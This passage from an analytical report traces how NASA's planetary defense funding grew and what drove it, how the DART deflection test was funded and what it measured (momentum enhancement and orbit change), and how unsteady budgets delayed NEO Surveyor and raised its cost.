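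Neither asteroid produced a visible jump in funding. Chelyabinsk injured people and 2024 YR4 briefly had the highest level of official attention, so they were about as likely to raise funding as any event short of a disaster. An asteroid that killed thousands of people might well have a different effect.

### Plans to send astronauts to an asteroid

The FY2011 and FY2014 requests coincided with changes in human spaceflight, a much larger part of NASA. In 2009 the Obama administration asked a committee to review Constellation, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The committee called it "unsustainable" and proposed a "flexible path" that could include a visit to a near-Earth asteroid before a voyage to Mars.

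Months later, NASA's FY2011 request cancelled the Constellation program and raised the proposed budget for the asteroid search from $3.8 million to $20.8 million. NASA told Congress that the objects the search would find "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later in 2010, President Obama's national space policy directed the agency to send astronauts to an asteroid by 2025.

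The plan had changed by the FY2014 request. Under the new Asteroid Redirect Mission, a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could explore it. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and it proposed doubling the search budget to $40.5 million. It said the information from the search would "support the proposed mission to retrieve an asteroid".

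The timing of the increases supports this explanation, and NASA itself gave human spaceflight as a reason for them. An extra $20 million for telescopes to find destinations for astronauts was also small compared with the cost of human spaceflight, which runs to billions of dollars a year.

However, officials may have already wanted a better search and mentioned astronauts because they expected the White House and Congress to like the idea. The National Research Council's review may also have prompted the FY2011 request, since it appeared at the same time and NASA cited it too. The link to human spaceflight is clearer for FY2014, because Dreier mentions no comparable study behind that increase and the Asteroid Redirect Mission could not go ahead without a target.

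Human spaceflight explains why the budget first rose better than it explains why the money lasted. SpaceNews also credits the Asteroid Redirect Mission with the search's first boost, but adds that the funding remained after the mission "faded away". If the only purpose had been to find an asteroid for astronauts to visit, NASA could have returned the search to its old budget. By then the search had more observers, more telescope time and a legal goal it was failing to meet, any of which would have made a cut harder to defend.

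### A new office and its own budget line

The September 2014 audit, which found that one employee oversaw the whole search, also criticised the search's loose structure and recommended a formal programme. NASA officials used the recommendation to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office took charge of finding hazardous asteroids, issuing warnings and coordinating with other agencies and countries.

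The audit appeared a few months before the FY2016 request, which rose by $10 million, and may have contributed to the increase. The office had no immediate effect on White House requests, which stayed at their earlier level of $50 million for FY2017 and FY2018.

The asteroid search next got its own budget line. Until FY2018 it was a small part of the account that pays for planetary research. That year NASA renamed it "Planetary Defense" and made it a major programme, on the same level as Mars Exploration. In FY2019 the request tripled to $150 million as NASA formally proposed DART. The new budget line and the DART proposal came so close together that it is unclear from the dates which helped the other more. DART may have been a reason for the new line as well as a result of it, because building spacecraft requires a larger and more visible budget than buying telescope time.

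A separate budget line matters because scientists judge most planetary missions by what they are likely to discover, while planetary defense is an applied science whose main purpose is protection. The National Academies noted in 2019 that planetary defense missions were at a disadvantage when they competed with exploratory missions for funds. Some scientists argued that scarce research money should not go to applied work at all. Once planetary defense had its own line, a telescope for finding dangerous asteroids no longer had to compete with a probe to Venus. In FY2024 planetary defense received $296.7 million, more than the $255.0 million for Mars Exploration, although a separate project to bring back samples from Mars had another $310 million.

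Despite the budget line, planetary defense was still losing out to high-profile projects such as Mars Sample Return, according to an internal NASA assessment drafted in July 2023. NASA never released the assessment, because its drafters expected resistance from the science directorate and the agency's leaders.

Having a budget line also does not guarantee that funding will last. SpaceNews pointed out in 2019 that funding would probably start to fall in 2021, as NASA finished building DART, unless another mission followed. NEO Surveyor became that mission. Lindley Johnson, who then headed the office, said in 2021 that its funding had reached about the right level and that "our challenge will be to keep it there." The same problem is approaching again. The FY2026 request projects that planetary defense funding will rise to $346.3 million in FY2027, then fall to $81.0 million in FY2028 because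 NASA has planned no new mission to follow NEO Surveyor. That is still 22 times the FY2009 budget, but almost half of it would go to operating the telescope.

### What the public wanted

In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60 percent of Americans said watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, more than for any of the agency's other tasks. Another 30 percent thought it important but less urgent. Among Democrats, 64 percent called it a top priority, as did 57 percent of Republicans.

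Pew had found much the same in 2018, when the programme received $76 million. Its budget had almost quadrupled by FY2024, so a change in public opinion cannot explain the later growth. The two surveys are weaker evidence about 2010 to 2014, when the first increases came. Opinion may have shifted in those years, particularly after Chelyabinsk.

The survey also shows that a program's popularity is only loosely connected to its funding. Sending astronauts to the Moon and Mars ranked at the bottom of the public's priorities, yet NASA's exploration account received $7.6 billion in FY2024, about 26 times as much as planetary defense. One reason is that respondents could call something a top priority without choosing what NASA should give up for it. Few people are likely to change their vote over an asteroid telescope, while companies and regions that depend on human spaceflight have much more at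 stake. Broad support probably made it safe for legislators to vote for planetary defense funding once someone had proposed it.

### Who asked for each increase

In 2023 Dreier argued from this history that frightening events lead to new policy, while money comes when planetary defense helps NASA do something it already wants to do. His examples are the close approach of 1989 and the comet impact of 1994, which preceded Congress's first directions to NASA, and concern about Apophis in 2004, which preceded the 2005 Act. None of these events led to a large budget. The later increases came when the search could find destinations for astronauts, and when DART could provide work for a laboratory in Maryland. Dreier also credited determined individuals inside NASA and Congress, and concluded that most of the growth began with NASA's own requests.

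The budget record supports that conclusion up to FY2016. Annual funding rose by $46.3 million between FY2009 and FY2016, and the President had requested all but $2 million of that increase.

In each of the next two years, by contrast, the White House asked for $50 million, but the programme received $60 million and then $76 million. The whole increase went to DART, whose funding grew from $6.4 million in FY2016 to $41.0 million in FY2018, while funding for the rest of the programme fell from $43.6 million to $35.0 million. Congress was funding a particular spacecraft that NASA had not yet formally proposed, and the increase did not benefit the search for asteroids.

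In FY2019 the budget rose by $81 million, of which $74 million was within the request. Over the whole decade, requests account for about three quarters of the growth. But that share includes DART's growth in FY2019, and Congress had begun to fund DART before NASA adopted it. If that growth is attributed to Congress, the share that began with requests falls below half.

Congress has since taken the lead in funding NEO Surveyor as well. For FY2023 the mission needed $170 million, NASA asked for $40 million, and Congress provided $90 million. In FY2024 the mission received $46 million more than NASA requested, though NASA may have moved some of that money itself with the appropriations committees' agreement. Congress made the FY2026 addition.

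Dreier's claim that growth came from NASA's requests is therefore right about the first increases but much weaker for the period after 2016. His wider claim, that money goes to projects that serve existing interests, is better supported, because DART also served an established institution. But it is hard to disprove, because almost any programme that Congress funds will be useful to some agency, laboratory or district. Finding such an interest afterwards does not show that it was decisive. The claim would be more convincing if he could also explain why similar interests did not bring in money at other times.

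Dreier is also an advocate. He is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, which lobbies for planetary defense and for NEO Surveyor in particular, and his argument doubles as advice on how to win funds. This calls for more caution about the motives he attributes to officials than about his budget figures, which he drew mainly from official documents. A larger problem is that this is the history of one programme. Several things changed together in 2010 and again between FY2017 and FY2019, so their effects are hard to separate, and there is no comparable case without the 2005 Act.

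### How the mandates still mattered

The dates show that a mandate alone was not enough to bring in money, though it may still have been necessary. The case for the 2005 Act is that it gave planetary defense a claim on NASA's budget that did not depend on scientific competition or plans for astronauts, and that people inside and outside the agency used this claim when they asked for funds.

The NEO Surveyor telescope is the best example. In September 2020 the Inspector General's office recommended that NASA work with Congress and request money to complete the survey required by the Act. NASA agreed and committed funding to the telescope in FY2023. Auditors can press an agency much harder to meet a legal duty than to pursue a good idea. In 2022 several Republicans on the House science committee also cited the Act against NASA's leaders, complaining that the agency had "failed to plan, develop,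 and implement a program to achieve this goal."

The 2005 Act's mandate also influenced what NASA bought. NEO Surveyor has to find at least two thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 metres within five years, and its goal is 90 percent within twelve, figures that come almost directly from the Act. A search for asteroids that astronauts could visit would need to find only a few suitable ones. The mandate may also help explain why the asteroid survey kept its funding after the Asteroid Redirect Mission ended, because NASA still had to find dangerous asteroids.

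After a 2022 law instructed NASA to prioritize NEO Surveyor, the next budget request included $209.7 million for the telescope, more than five times the previous year's $40 million. No comparable increase followed the 2005 Act. The 2022 law named a mission that engineers had already designed, whereas the 2005 Act set a target and left NASA to work out how to reach it.

Even so, the law may not have caused the jump. In September 2022 DART changed an asteroid's orbit. In November NASA approved NEO Surveyor for final design and construction. Spacecraft become expensive at that stage, so a larger budget request would normally have followed with or without a new law.

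## How the DART deflection test was funded and what it showed

DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, was the first spacecraft NASA built with planetary defense money. In September 2022 it crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger to Earth, and changed the asteroid's orbit around a larger companion. The mission cost $324.5 million from early design to the end of operations. Congress began paying for it two years before NASA formally proposed it.

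### Money before a proposal

The 2019 budget table by Dreier also lists DART's own funding.

| Fiscal year | DART funding ($ million) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.4 | Actual |
| 2017 | 16.1 | Actual |
| 2018 | 41.0 | Actual |
| 2019 | 98.0 | Actual |
| 2020 | 72.4 | Proposed |
| 2021 | 66.4 | Projected |
| 2022 | 9.1 | Projected |
| 2023 | 4.5 | Projected |

These amounts add up to $313.9 million, about 3 percent less than the final cost. If both totals cover the same work, DART stayed close to the budget NASA planned in 2019.

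DART received $57.1 million in FY2017 and FY2018, before the formal proposal. The $36 million that Congress added to the requests for those years covers most of it. The other $21.1 million fitted within the requested totals, so either NASA had already set aside some money for DART or some of the money for the asteroid search went to DART instead. NASA probably had planned some of the work, since DART received $6.4 million in FY2016, when Congress added nothing to the request.

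The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland, managed DART. In 2017 it was finishing the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that studies the Sun, and according to Dreier it had no other planetary mission in preparation. APL was contributing to Europa Clipper, a mission to one of Jupiter's moons, but did not manage it. DART would give its engineers their next project, and Dreier thinks this probably explains Congress's sudden interest.

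The amounts, the order of events and APL's role are matters of record, but Dreier is inferring why Congress added the money. He does not quote a legislator or an appropriations bill to support his explanation. The timing fits it, because the first increase above the request came as APL was running out of planetary work.

Dreier has since written that APL sought support in both Congress and NASA, though he cites no source for this. He has also argued that DART suited NASA's new science leaders, who saw a cheap, quick mission as part of the agency's duty to the public. His source is a 2023 interview with Thomas Zurbuchen, who had run the science directorate. Zurbuchen knew about the decision firsthand, so his account is better evidence than an inference from timing, but he gave it after the mission had succeeded.

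DART also had a technical case. Specialists had ranked a kinetic impact test as the most important space mission for dealing with asteroids, according to *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023). That ranking helps to explain why Congress found the mission respectable, but not why the money arrived in FY2017. The gap in APL's work might explain the timing.

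### The collision

Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits Didymos, an asteroid roughly five times as wide, at a distance of 1.2 kilometres. DART weighed 579 kilograms when it hit Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. It struck within 25 metres of the asteroid's centre, at 6.1 kilometres a second. The collision was head-on, so it slowed Dimorphos and left it in a tighter orbit that takes less time to complete.

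NASA chose a pair of asteroids so that astronomers could measure the result from Earth. Dimorphos orbits Didymos at only about 18 centimetres a second, so a change of a few millimetres a second measurably alters its orbit. An asteroid orbiting the Sun alone moves at tens of kilometres a second. The same push would change its speed by about one part in ten million, and astronomers might need years to detect the effect.

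From Earth, the pair looks like a single point of light that dims slightly whenever one asteroid passes through the other's shadow. Astronomers time these eclipses to find the orbital period. Bright debris from the impact hid the dimming, and astronomers did not detect an eclipse until 29.5 hours after the collision. Radar detected Dimorphos about 12 hours after the impact, but it gave only a rough estimate that the period had shortened by 36 minutes, plus or minus 15 minutes.

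Before the impact, NASA defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in Dimorphos's orbital period. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reported that the impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 22 minutes. That change of 33 minutes was 27 times the minimum. The uncertainty is one minute either way at three standard deviations, so the true change almost certainly lies between 32 and 34 minutes. The team used two independent methods, one of which relied only on the eclipses, and both gave the same answer.

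Any spacecraft that hit Dimorphos would easily have met the minimum, so in practice the criterion tested whether a spacecraft could find and hit a 150-metre asteroid at high speed. If Dimorphos had absorbed DART and thrown off no debris, the period would have changed by about 7 minutes, nearly six times the required amount. A simulation in *Libration-induced Orbit Period Variations Following the DART Impact* (2021) gave a figure of about 9 minutes.

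Researchers had expected debris to add to the push, and their simulations allowed for a change of more than 40 minutes. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes the 33-minute change as much greater than predicted, but that is true only of the prediction without debris.

### The extra push from debris

A spacecraft that hits an asteroid transfers its momentum, which is its mass multiplied by its speed. The collision also blasts rock out of the asteroid, mostly back towards where the spacecraft came from, and the recoil adds to the push. The momentum enhancement factor, written β (beta), is the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. A β of 1 means the debris added nothing, and a β above 2 means the debris contributed more than the spacecraft did.

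To find β, researchers first had to convert the change in period into a change in speed. For *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (2023), Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the collision, varying the asteroids' shapes, their orbit and the direction of the debris within the known uncertainties. They concluded that DART had slowed Dimorphos by 2.70 ± 0.10 millimetres a second.

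Calculating β required the mass of Dimorphos, which nobody had measured. Images gave its approximate volume, but its density could have been anywhere from 1,500 to 3,300 kilograms per cubic metre. Slowing a heavier asteroid by the same amount takes more momentum, so β ranged from 2.2 at the lowest density to 4.9 at the highest. At 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, which would make Dimorphos about as dense as Didymos, β was 3.61.

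Later work points to the lower end of that range. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, used pictures of the debris from the Hubble Space Telescope and from LICIACube, a small Italian spacecraft that flew past Dimorphos minutes after the collision. They adjusted the sizes, speeds and directions of simulated particles until the simulated pictures matched the real ones, then added up the particles' momentum. This gave a β of 2.13 ± 0.19 without requiring an assumed mass for Dimorphos.

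The same model gives 2.04 for the effect on the pair's path around the Sun, close to the 2.0 that other researchers had earlier estimated by tracking that path. The agreement is encouraging because the two estimates come from different kinds of observation. But the paper is still a preprint, and its result depends heavily on debris that is hard to see. In the solution the team examined most closely, particles faster than 1 metre a second made up 4 percent of the ejected mass but supplied 71 percent of the extra push.

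If the new figure is right, Dimorphos has a density of about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre, slightly below the range that Cheng and colleagues considered. Europe's Hera spacecraft, which reached the asteroids in autumn 2026, should test this by measuring Dimorphos's mass.

### How far the push would move an asteroid

For a collision along a single line, the change in an asteroid's speed is

Δv = β × m × U ÷ M

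Here Δv is the change in speed, m is the mass of the spacecraft, U is its impact speed and M is the mass of the asteroid. DART's mass of 579.4 kilograms and speed of 6,145 metres a second give it a momentum of 3.56 million kilogram-metres a second. Cheng and colleagues treated Dimorphos as a flattened ball measuring 177 by 174 by 116 metres. At a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, a body of that size has a mass of 4.49 billion kilograms.

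Dividing the momentum by that mass gives 0.79 millimetres a second, the change in the asteroid's speed from the spacecraft's momentum alone. Multiplying by a β of 3.61 gives 2.86 millimetres a second. For a lighter asteroid of 2.68 billion kilograms, β is 2.13 and the result is almost the same, 2.82, because both calculations start from the same measured orbit change. Both results are 4 to 6 percent above the published 2.70 because the formula ignores the angles between the spacecraft's path, the debris and the asteroid's motion.

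The collision hardly changed the pair's path around the Sun. Dimorphos contains less than 1 percent of the pair's mass if the two asteroids are equally dense, so the push changed the pair's speed around the Sun by only about a hundredth of a millimetre a second. If a threatening asteroid had the mass of Dimorphos but no companion, an impact like DART's could change its speed along its direction of travel by 2.7 millimetres a second.

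The simplest estimate of how far a push shifts an asteroid multiplies the change in speed by the time elapsed, as if the asteroid moved in a straight line. An orbiting asteroid shifts further than that, because a push along its path also changes its orbital period. On a nearly circular orbit, the percentage change in the period is about three times the percentage change in speed. DART, for example, slowed Dimorphos by about 1.5 percent and shortened its period by 4.6 percent. The asteroid therefore ends up ahead of or behind where it would have been by about three times the straight-line distance.

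| Time after the push | Straight-line estimate | Drift along the orbit | Drift as a share of Earth's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 850 km | 2,560 km | 0.4 |
| 25 years | 2,130 km | 6,390 km | 1.0 |

An asteroid heading for the centre of Earth's disc has to shift by at least one Earth radius, 6,371 kilometres, to miss. By this estimate, one DART-sized push would change its arrival time by only 8 or 9 seconds a year, which would barely be enough after 25 years. With ten years' warning, it would take two or three pushes. Moving the asteroid by Earth's full diameter in ten years would take about five, because its arrival time would have to change by about 42 seconds a year.

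These figures are for a nearly circular orbit about as far from the Sun as Earth's, and they leave out the planets' gravity. Many dangerous asteroids have more elongated orbits, and for them the effect depends on where along the orbit the spacecraft strikes. A close pass by a planet on the way could magnify the shift or cancel part of it. Earth's gravity also pulls an approaching asteroid inwards, so a safe miss requires a shift of somewhat more than one Earth radius.

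For a larger asteroid, size matters much more than any of these refinements. If β and density stay the same, an asteroid 300 metres across receives about an eighth of the change in speed and drifts about 850 kilometres in 25 years. A 1-kilometre asteroid drifts only about 23 kilometres in that time.

The disagreement over β affects how heavy a spacecraft a future mission would need. To deflect an asteroid of known mass by the same amount at the same impact speed, the spacecraft would need to be 1.7 times as heavy with a β of 2.13 as with a β of 3.61.

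### What one test leaves open

DART showed that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid and measurably change its orbit, but not how other asteroids would respond. Before the impact, the simulations in *Effects of impact and target parameters* (2022) gave values of β from 1 to 5 for Dimorphos alone, depending mainly on the strength of its material. Cheng and colleagues point out that different combinations of strength, porosity and internal friction can also produce the same β. Researchers therefore cannot tell from one asteroid's β which of its properties made the impact effective, and they need to know this to predict the result on another.

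Hera's first images show that DART's impact flattened the side of Dimorphos it struck into a crater as wide as the asteroid, IT-Online reports. The rest of the surface looks much as it did before. Dimorphos is now tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across surround it and its companion, Didymos. A similar impact might break up a much smaller or weaker asteroid instead of moving it in one piece. That could help if the fragments were small and spread out in time, but large fragments might still hit Earth.

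DART also had years of preparation that an emergency might not allow. It was first funded in FY2016, launched in November 2021, and reached its target ten months later. A government facing a known impact could fund a mission faster, but DART did not test launching at short notice.

NASA could also choose a convenient target. Astronomers had discovered Dimorphos in 2003 and observed it and Didymos for almost two decades. According to Thomas and colleagues, the two were among the easiest near-Earth asteroid pairs for a spacecraft to reach. DART hit Dimorphos eight days before the pair came closest to Earth that autumn, when astronomers could observe it best by radar. An asteroid on course for Earth might be poorly studied and much harder to reach.

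The test did not lead directly to a standing deflection programme. In 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that uncertain budgets and staff shortages were hindering concrete long-range plans for planetary defense. It recommended that NASA write a detailed strategy and a roadmap for a programme it could sustain.

### Why the test was easier to fund than the search

DART had a limited cost, and legislators who voted for it could see when the spending would stop. Its funding peaked at $98 million in FY2019, and NASA expected it to fall to $4.5 million by FY2023. By contrast, NEO Surveyor has a budget of $1.6 billion, about five times DART's cost, and may need 12 years of observations to reach its goal. Ground-based surveys need money every year the search continues.

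DART's result was also easy to understand. The spacecraft would hit or miss on a known date, and telescopes would soon show whether the asteroid's orbital period had changed by at least 73 seconds. A survey, by contrast, adds to a catalogue for decades, and the good news it produces is usually that another asteroid will not hit Earth. Even when a survey does well, the public may hear only that it has fallen short of its 90 percent target.

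DART's benefits within the space industry were concentrated too. The mission gave APL a large project, so the laboratory had good reason to campaign for it. Dreier adds that DART carried technology demonstrations from other NASA centres, which gave those centres a stake in the mission. NASA divides its money for asteroid searches among observatories, data centres and research teams, partly through yearly competitions, so each recipient has less to gain from a larger search budget than APL had from DART.

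DART's low price cannot fully explain its funding, because the rest of the planetary defense programme was also cheap and lost funding while DART's budget grew. The fixed end date, the visible result and the single laboratory in charge seem more important. But this compares only two kinds of project, and Congress later gave NEO Surveyor more than NASA requested even though it was slow and expensive, so the features that helped DART are not essential for funding.

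They also have little to do with how much a project reduces the danger. DART found no asteroids, and a spacecraft like it is useful only against an asteroid that astronomers have found well in advance.

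## How unsteady funding delayed NEO Surveyor and raised its cost

NASA is building the NEO Surveyor space telescope to find asteroids that a spacecraft like DART might one day have to deflect. In May 2021 the agency expected it to cost between $896 million and $991 million and to launch in the first half of 2026. By November 2022 the expected cost had risen to $1,595 million, and NASA was committing only to a launch no later than June 2028. The scientist in charge said in 2022 that the project had no technical difficulties, but NASA had cut the project's budget shortly before construction was due to start.

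### Why the telescope looks for heat

Ground-based telescopes have found 97 percent of the known near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. They detect reflected sunlight, so they struggle with asteroids as dark as coal. An infrared telescope detects the heat an asteroid gives off after the Sun has warmed it. Dark asteroids absorb more sunlight than pale ones, which makes them slightly easier to see in infrared.

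In simplified form, if p is the share of sunlight an asteroid reflects, D is its diameter and ∝ means "is proportional to", then

Reflected light ∝ p × D²

Heat ∝ (1 − p) × D²

An asteroid that reflects 5 percent of the sunlight reaching it is a fifth as bright in visible light as one of the same size that reflects 25 percent. In infrared, the darker asteroid is about a quarter brighter, because it absorbs 95 percent of the sunlight and the other absorbs 75 percent.

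The same arithmetic shows why optical telescopes are poor at measuring size. A dark asteroid that looks as bright as the pale one in visible light must be 2.2 times as wide, with 11 times the volume. In infrared, mistaking one for the other would throw off the estimated diameter by only about 13 percent. The heat an asteroid gives off also depends on its temperature. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* explains that astronomers can work out the temperature by comparing two infrared wavelengths, and NEO Surveyor will observe in two.

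Earth's atmosphere blocks much of this infrared light, so the telescope has to go into space. It will work 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, in the direction of the Sun, behind a sunshade six metres tall. Clouds and daylight will not interrupt it. It will also search parts of the sky near the Sun, where glare hides asteroids from telescopes on the ground.

NASA has already searched for asteroids in infrared with the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer, which it launched in 2009 to study faint stars and galaxies. In late 2013 NASA brought the telescope out of hibernation to look for near-Earth objects, and by the time it shut down in August 2024, it had discovered 215 of them and measured more than 3,000. Astronomers have therefore tested the method more thoroughly for measuring asteroids than for finding them. The small number of discoveries is weak evidence of how well NEO Surveyor will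 search, because engineers designed NEO Surveyor for that task.

NASA requires NEO Surveyor to find two thirds of the hazardous asteroids within five years, while finding 90 percent within twelve years is only a goal. The planned mission lasts five years, according to *NASA* (2026), the latest yearly review of NASA's largest projects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The telescope will therefore probably need more money approved before it can reach 90 percent.

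Amy Mainzer, the astronomer who leads the mission, estimated that reaching 90 percent would take about ten years with NEO Surveyor and decades without it (*Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, SpacePolicyOnline.com, April 2022). She has an obvious interest in the telescope, but her estimate of decades without it fits the recent pace of about two percentage points a year. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should shorten that time by speeding up the search from the ground.

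### From NEOCam to NEO Surveyor

The telescope began as the Near-Earth Object Camera, or NEOCam, which Mainzer led from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Her team entered it in Discovery, a competition for relatively cheap planetary missions that NASA judges largely on their science. In January 2017 NASA picked Lucy and Psyche, two spacecraft that would visit asteroids far from Earth. It paid for further study of NEOCam but did not commit to building it.

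Lucy and Psyche were meant to reveal how the planets formed, while NEOCam's main purpose was protection. Most Discovery proposals lose, so NEOCam's defeat does not by itself prove that the judges undervalued protection. But the Inspector General's office reports that the Small Bodies Assessment Group, a forum of asteroid scientists that advises NASA, linked the telescope's difficulty in winning selection to a view among scientists that planetary defense was not valuable.

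In September 2019, NASA took the NEOCam telescope out of the competition and recast it as NEO Surveyor, a planetary defense mission that did not need to win on its science. Planetary defense had its own budget line by then, and a National Academies study had endorsed a space-based infrared telescope earlier that year. Jim Bridenstine, NASA's Administrator at the time, was also an enthusiastic supporter.

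Planetary defense had its own budget line but still belonged to NASA's Planetary Science Division. NEO Surveyor therefore no longer had to compete with probes to other planets for selection, but it now had to compete with them for money in every yearly budget. In the first of these budgets, for FY2021, NASA did not provide the money the project had requested, and its schedule slipped.

### The FY2023 cut

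Each NASA budget request also projects funding for the following years. The FY2022 request showed how much the agency then expected NEO Surveyor to need. A year later, on 28 March 2022, NASA sent Congress a very different plan. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Plan in the FY2022 request | Plan in the FY2023 request |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 174.2 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 184.0 | 75.0 |
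| 2025 | 181.7 | 140.0 |
| 2026 | 128.1 | 200.0 |
| 2027 | — | 200.0 |
| Total shown | 668.0 | 654.9 |

The new plan hardly reduced the total. It cut $243 million from the first two years and restored most of it later, which delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028. Mainzer called the request "a complete shock". Congress had enacted the FY2022 budget two weeks earlier. The House appropriations committee had directed NASA to spend at least $143.3 million of that budget on NEO Surveyor and had welcomed the 2026 launch date.

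NASA's Deputy Administrator, Pam Melroy, explained the delay by saying that "we just had to set our priorities for the '23 budget". In that budget, NASA requested $7,988 million for its science directorate, the most it had ever asked for, and the $134.3 million missing from NEO Surveyor was less than 2 percent of that. But the planetary division was also paying for Europa Clipper and a series of missions to bring samples back from Mars, and NASA ranked these higher.

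The cut came around the time that the National Academies' new ten-year plan for planetary science, published in April 2022, strongly endorsed NEO Surveyor. Earlier plans had left out planetary defense, mainly because some scientists did not consider it science, but NASA had asked for the new one to include it. The National Academies committee had finished its recommendations without knowing that NASA was about to delay the telescope.

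NEO Surveyor received $90 million for FY2023, more than twice the request but only about half of what the project had expected to need. Engineers kept working on the instrument, which carried the greater technical risk, and put off work on the spacecraft that would carry it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory then had to renegotiate contracts with the two companies building most of the hardware, Space Dynamics Laboratory and BAE Systems. The new terms added $136 million to the cost, more than that year's $84.2 million shortfall.

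The shortage later affected the project's reserves, the money it keeps for problems it expects but can't yet identify. A 2023 law capped most discretionary spending for FY2024 and FY2025, and NASA gave NEO Surveyor no reserves until FY2025. By March 2025 the known risks exceeded the remaining reserves, so any new technical problem could have caused another delay and raised the cost further.

### How much of the increase came from the delay

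NASA's two estimates are 18 months apart.

| | May 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Design, construction and launch | $639.7 million | $1,361.5 million |
| Life-cycle cost | $896 million to $991 million | $1,595.1 million |
| Launch | February to June 2026 | No later than June 2028 |

NEO Surveyor's life-cycle cost, the total from early design to the end of operations, rose by between $604 million and $699 million, or 61 to 78 percent. The whole increase was in the work up to launch.

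The Inspector General's office attributes the increase to unstable funding. It says a lack of money forced NASA to replan the project in 2022, which raised the cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch by two years. But it gives a figure for only one component, $136 million for contracts, which is about a fifth of the increase. Even that sum may come on top of the increase, because the project's accounts later showed those contracts costing more than the new plan had allowed.

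The two figures are also different kinds of estimate. The first was a preliminary range, which NASA uses to plan budgets. The second was a formal commitment, which NASA makes only when it approves a project for final design and construction. According to GAO, a commitment includes reserves for the project's managers and usually an additional amount that headquarters can withhold. NEO Surveyor's commitment would probably have been higher than the early estimate even if the project had received all its money on time. High inflation in 2021 and 2022 would also have raised the cost on either schedule.

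A rough calculation supports this. Delays are expensive because a project goes on paying for staff, offices and test equipment while the work takes longer. If the work itself costs W and these overheads cost F a year, then a project that takes T years costs

C = W + F × T

NEO Surveyor's launch date slipped by 24 to 28 months. For overheads alone to explain the cost increase, they would have to be between about $260 million and $350 million a year, more than the $255.7 million the project received for all its work in FY2024. Renegotiated contracts and work done out of order also add to the cost of a delay, but they would have to add a great deal to account for the rest of the increase.

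The auditors show more convincingly that unstable funding delayed NEO Surveyor than that it raised the cost. The project had half the money it needed in FY2023, so it postponed work on the spacecraft, which led directly to the later launch. Unstable funding also added at least $136 million to the cost, and probably much more, but some of the overall increase would have appeared anyway as NASA moved from an early estimate to a firm one.

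The increase also came too early to trigger the legal safeguards against cost overruns. NASA has to notify Congress if a project's development cost is likely to exceed its baseline by 15 percent or more. Above 30 percent, the project cannot continue for long unless Congress reauthorizes it. These limits apply only after NASA sets a baseline, and NASA set NEO Surveyor's after the cost had risen, so GAO counts the telescope as within budget and on schedule. In January 2026 the project reported a lower development cost, although NASA had not finalized that estimate. If the lower figure holds, the 2022 commitment included more money than the project needed.

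The two-year delay also prolonged the danger from undiscovered asteroids, but only slightly. If an object of 140 metres or larger hits Earth once in 20,000 years and 55 percent of them are still unfound, the chance of an unforeseen impact in any two years is about 1 in 18,000. An official who postpones the search will almost certainly never see it cause harm. The extra cost is much more certain, but it falls on later budgets.

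### The office that speaks for planetary defense

Planetary defense has few people inside NASA to argue for it when the agency sets its priorities. In May 2025, the Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant, one contractor, and part-time help equivalent to about three full-time jobs. Another part of the Planetary Science Division manages NEO Surveyor and reports the project's progress to the office.

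Two reviews within NASA described the problem in 2023. The agency's policy office drafted the first, the unreleased assessment that described planetary defense losing out to Mars missions. It also blamed a shortage of staff and the low priority that planetary scientists gave planetary defense before 2022. NASA announced in March 2025 that it was closing the policy office.

The planetary defense staff wrote the second review and used it to ask for a deputy, an executive officer and a more senior rank for the head of the office. NASA's science managers discussed the proposal in March 2024 but had not acted on it by January 2025. One official told the auditors that the division wanted to raise the post's rank, but that positions elsewhere in the directorate had higher priority.

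NASA's planetary defense plan contains 42 tasks for offices across the agency, but the planetary defense office had too few staff to keep track of them all. The auditors found some offices that did not know they had any tasks. The planetary defense office also worked outside some of NASA's normal rules for managing programmes, which gave its small team more flexibility but left it without a standard way of presenting its needs to senior managers.

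A larger planetary defense office might not have prevented the FY2023 cut. NASA's leaders chose between NEO Surveyor and other missions, and they might have made the same choice even if a more senior official had argued against it. The Inspector General's office shows that planetary defense had little standing and that NEO Surveyor lost funding, but it does not show that the low standing caused the loss. It also thinks that standing is improving, partly because the National Academies now treat planetary defense as a priority.

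The auditors recommended that NASA commit to stable funding for NEO Surveyor, and NASA agreed. It promised enough money to reduce the risk of another launch delay, but said it also had to keep "a balanced science portfolio". This condition leaves room for another cut, because NASA had also weighed the telescope against its other missions in 2022.

### The budget disputes over FY2026 and FY2027

The FY2026 request would have cut NASA's science budget by 47 percent and, according to GAO, cancelled 19 of the agency's 36 major projects. It still included about $266 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, according to NASA, 4 percent more than the project received in FY2024.

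Congress rejected almost all the cuts in January 2026, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Kiraly. NASA science received $7.25 billion, 1 percent less than the year before. Congress also gave legal force to the statement accompanying the bill, which sets out instructions for individual programmes, so NASA has less freedom to depart from those instructions.

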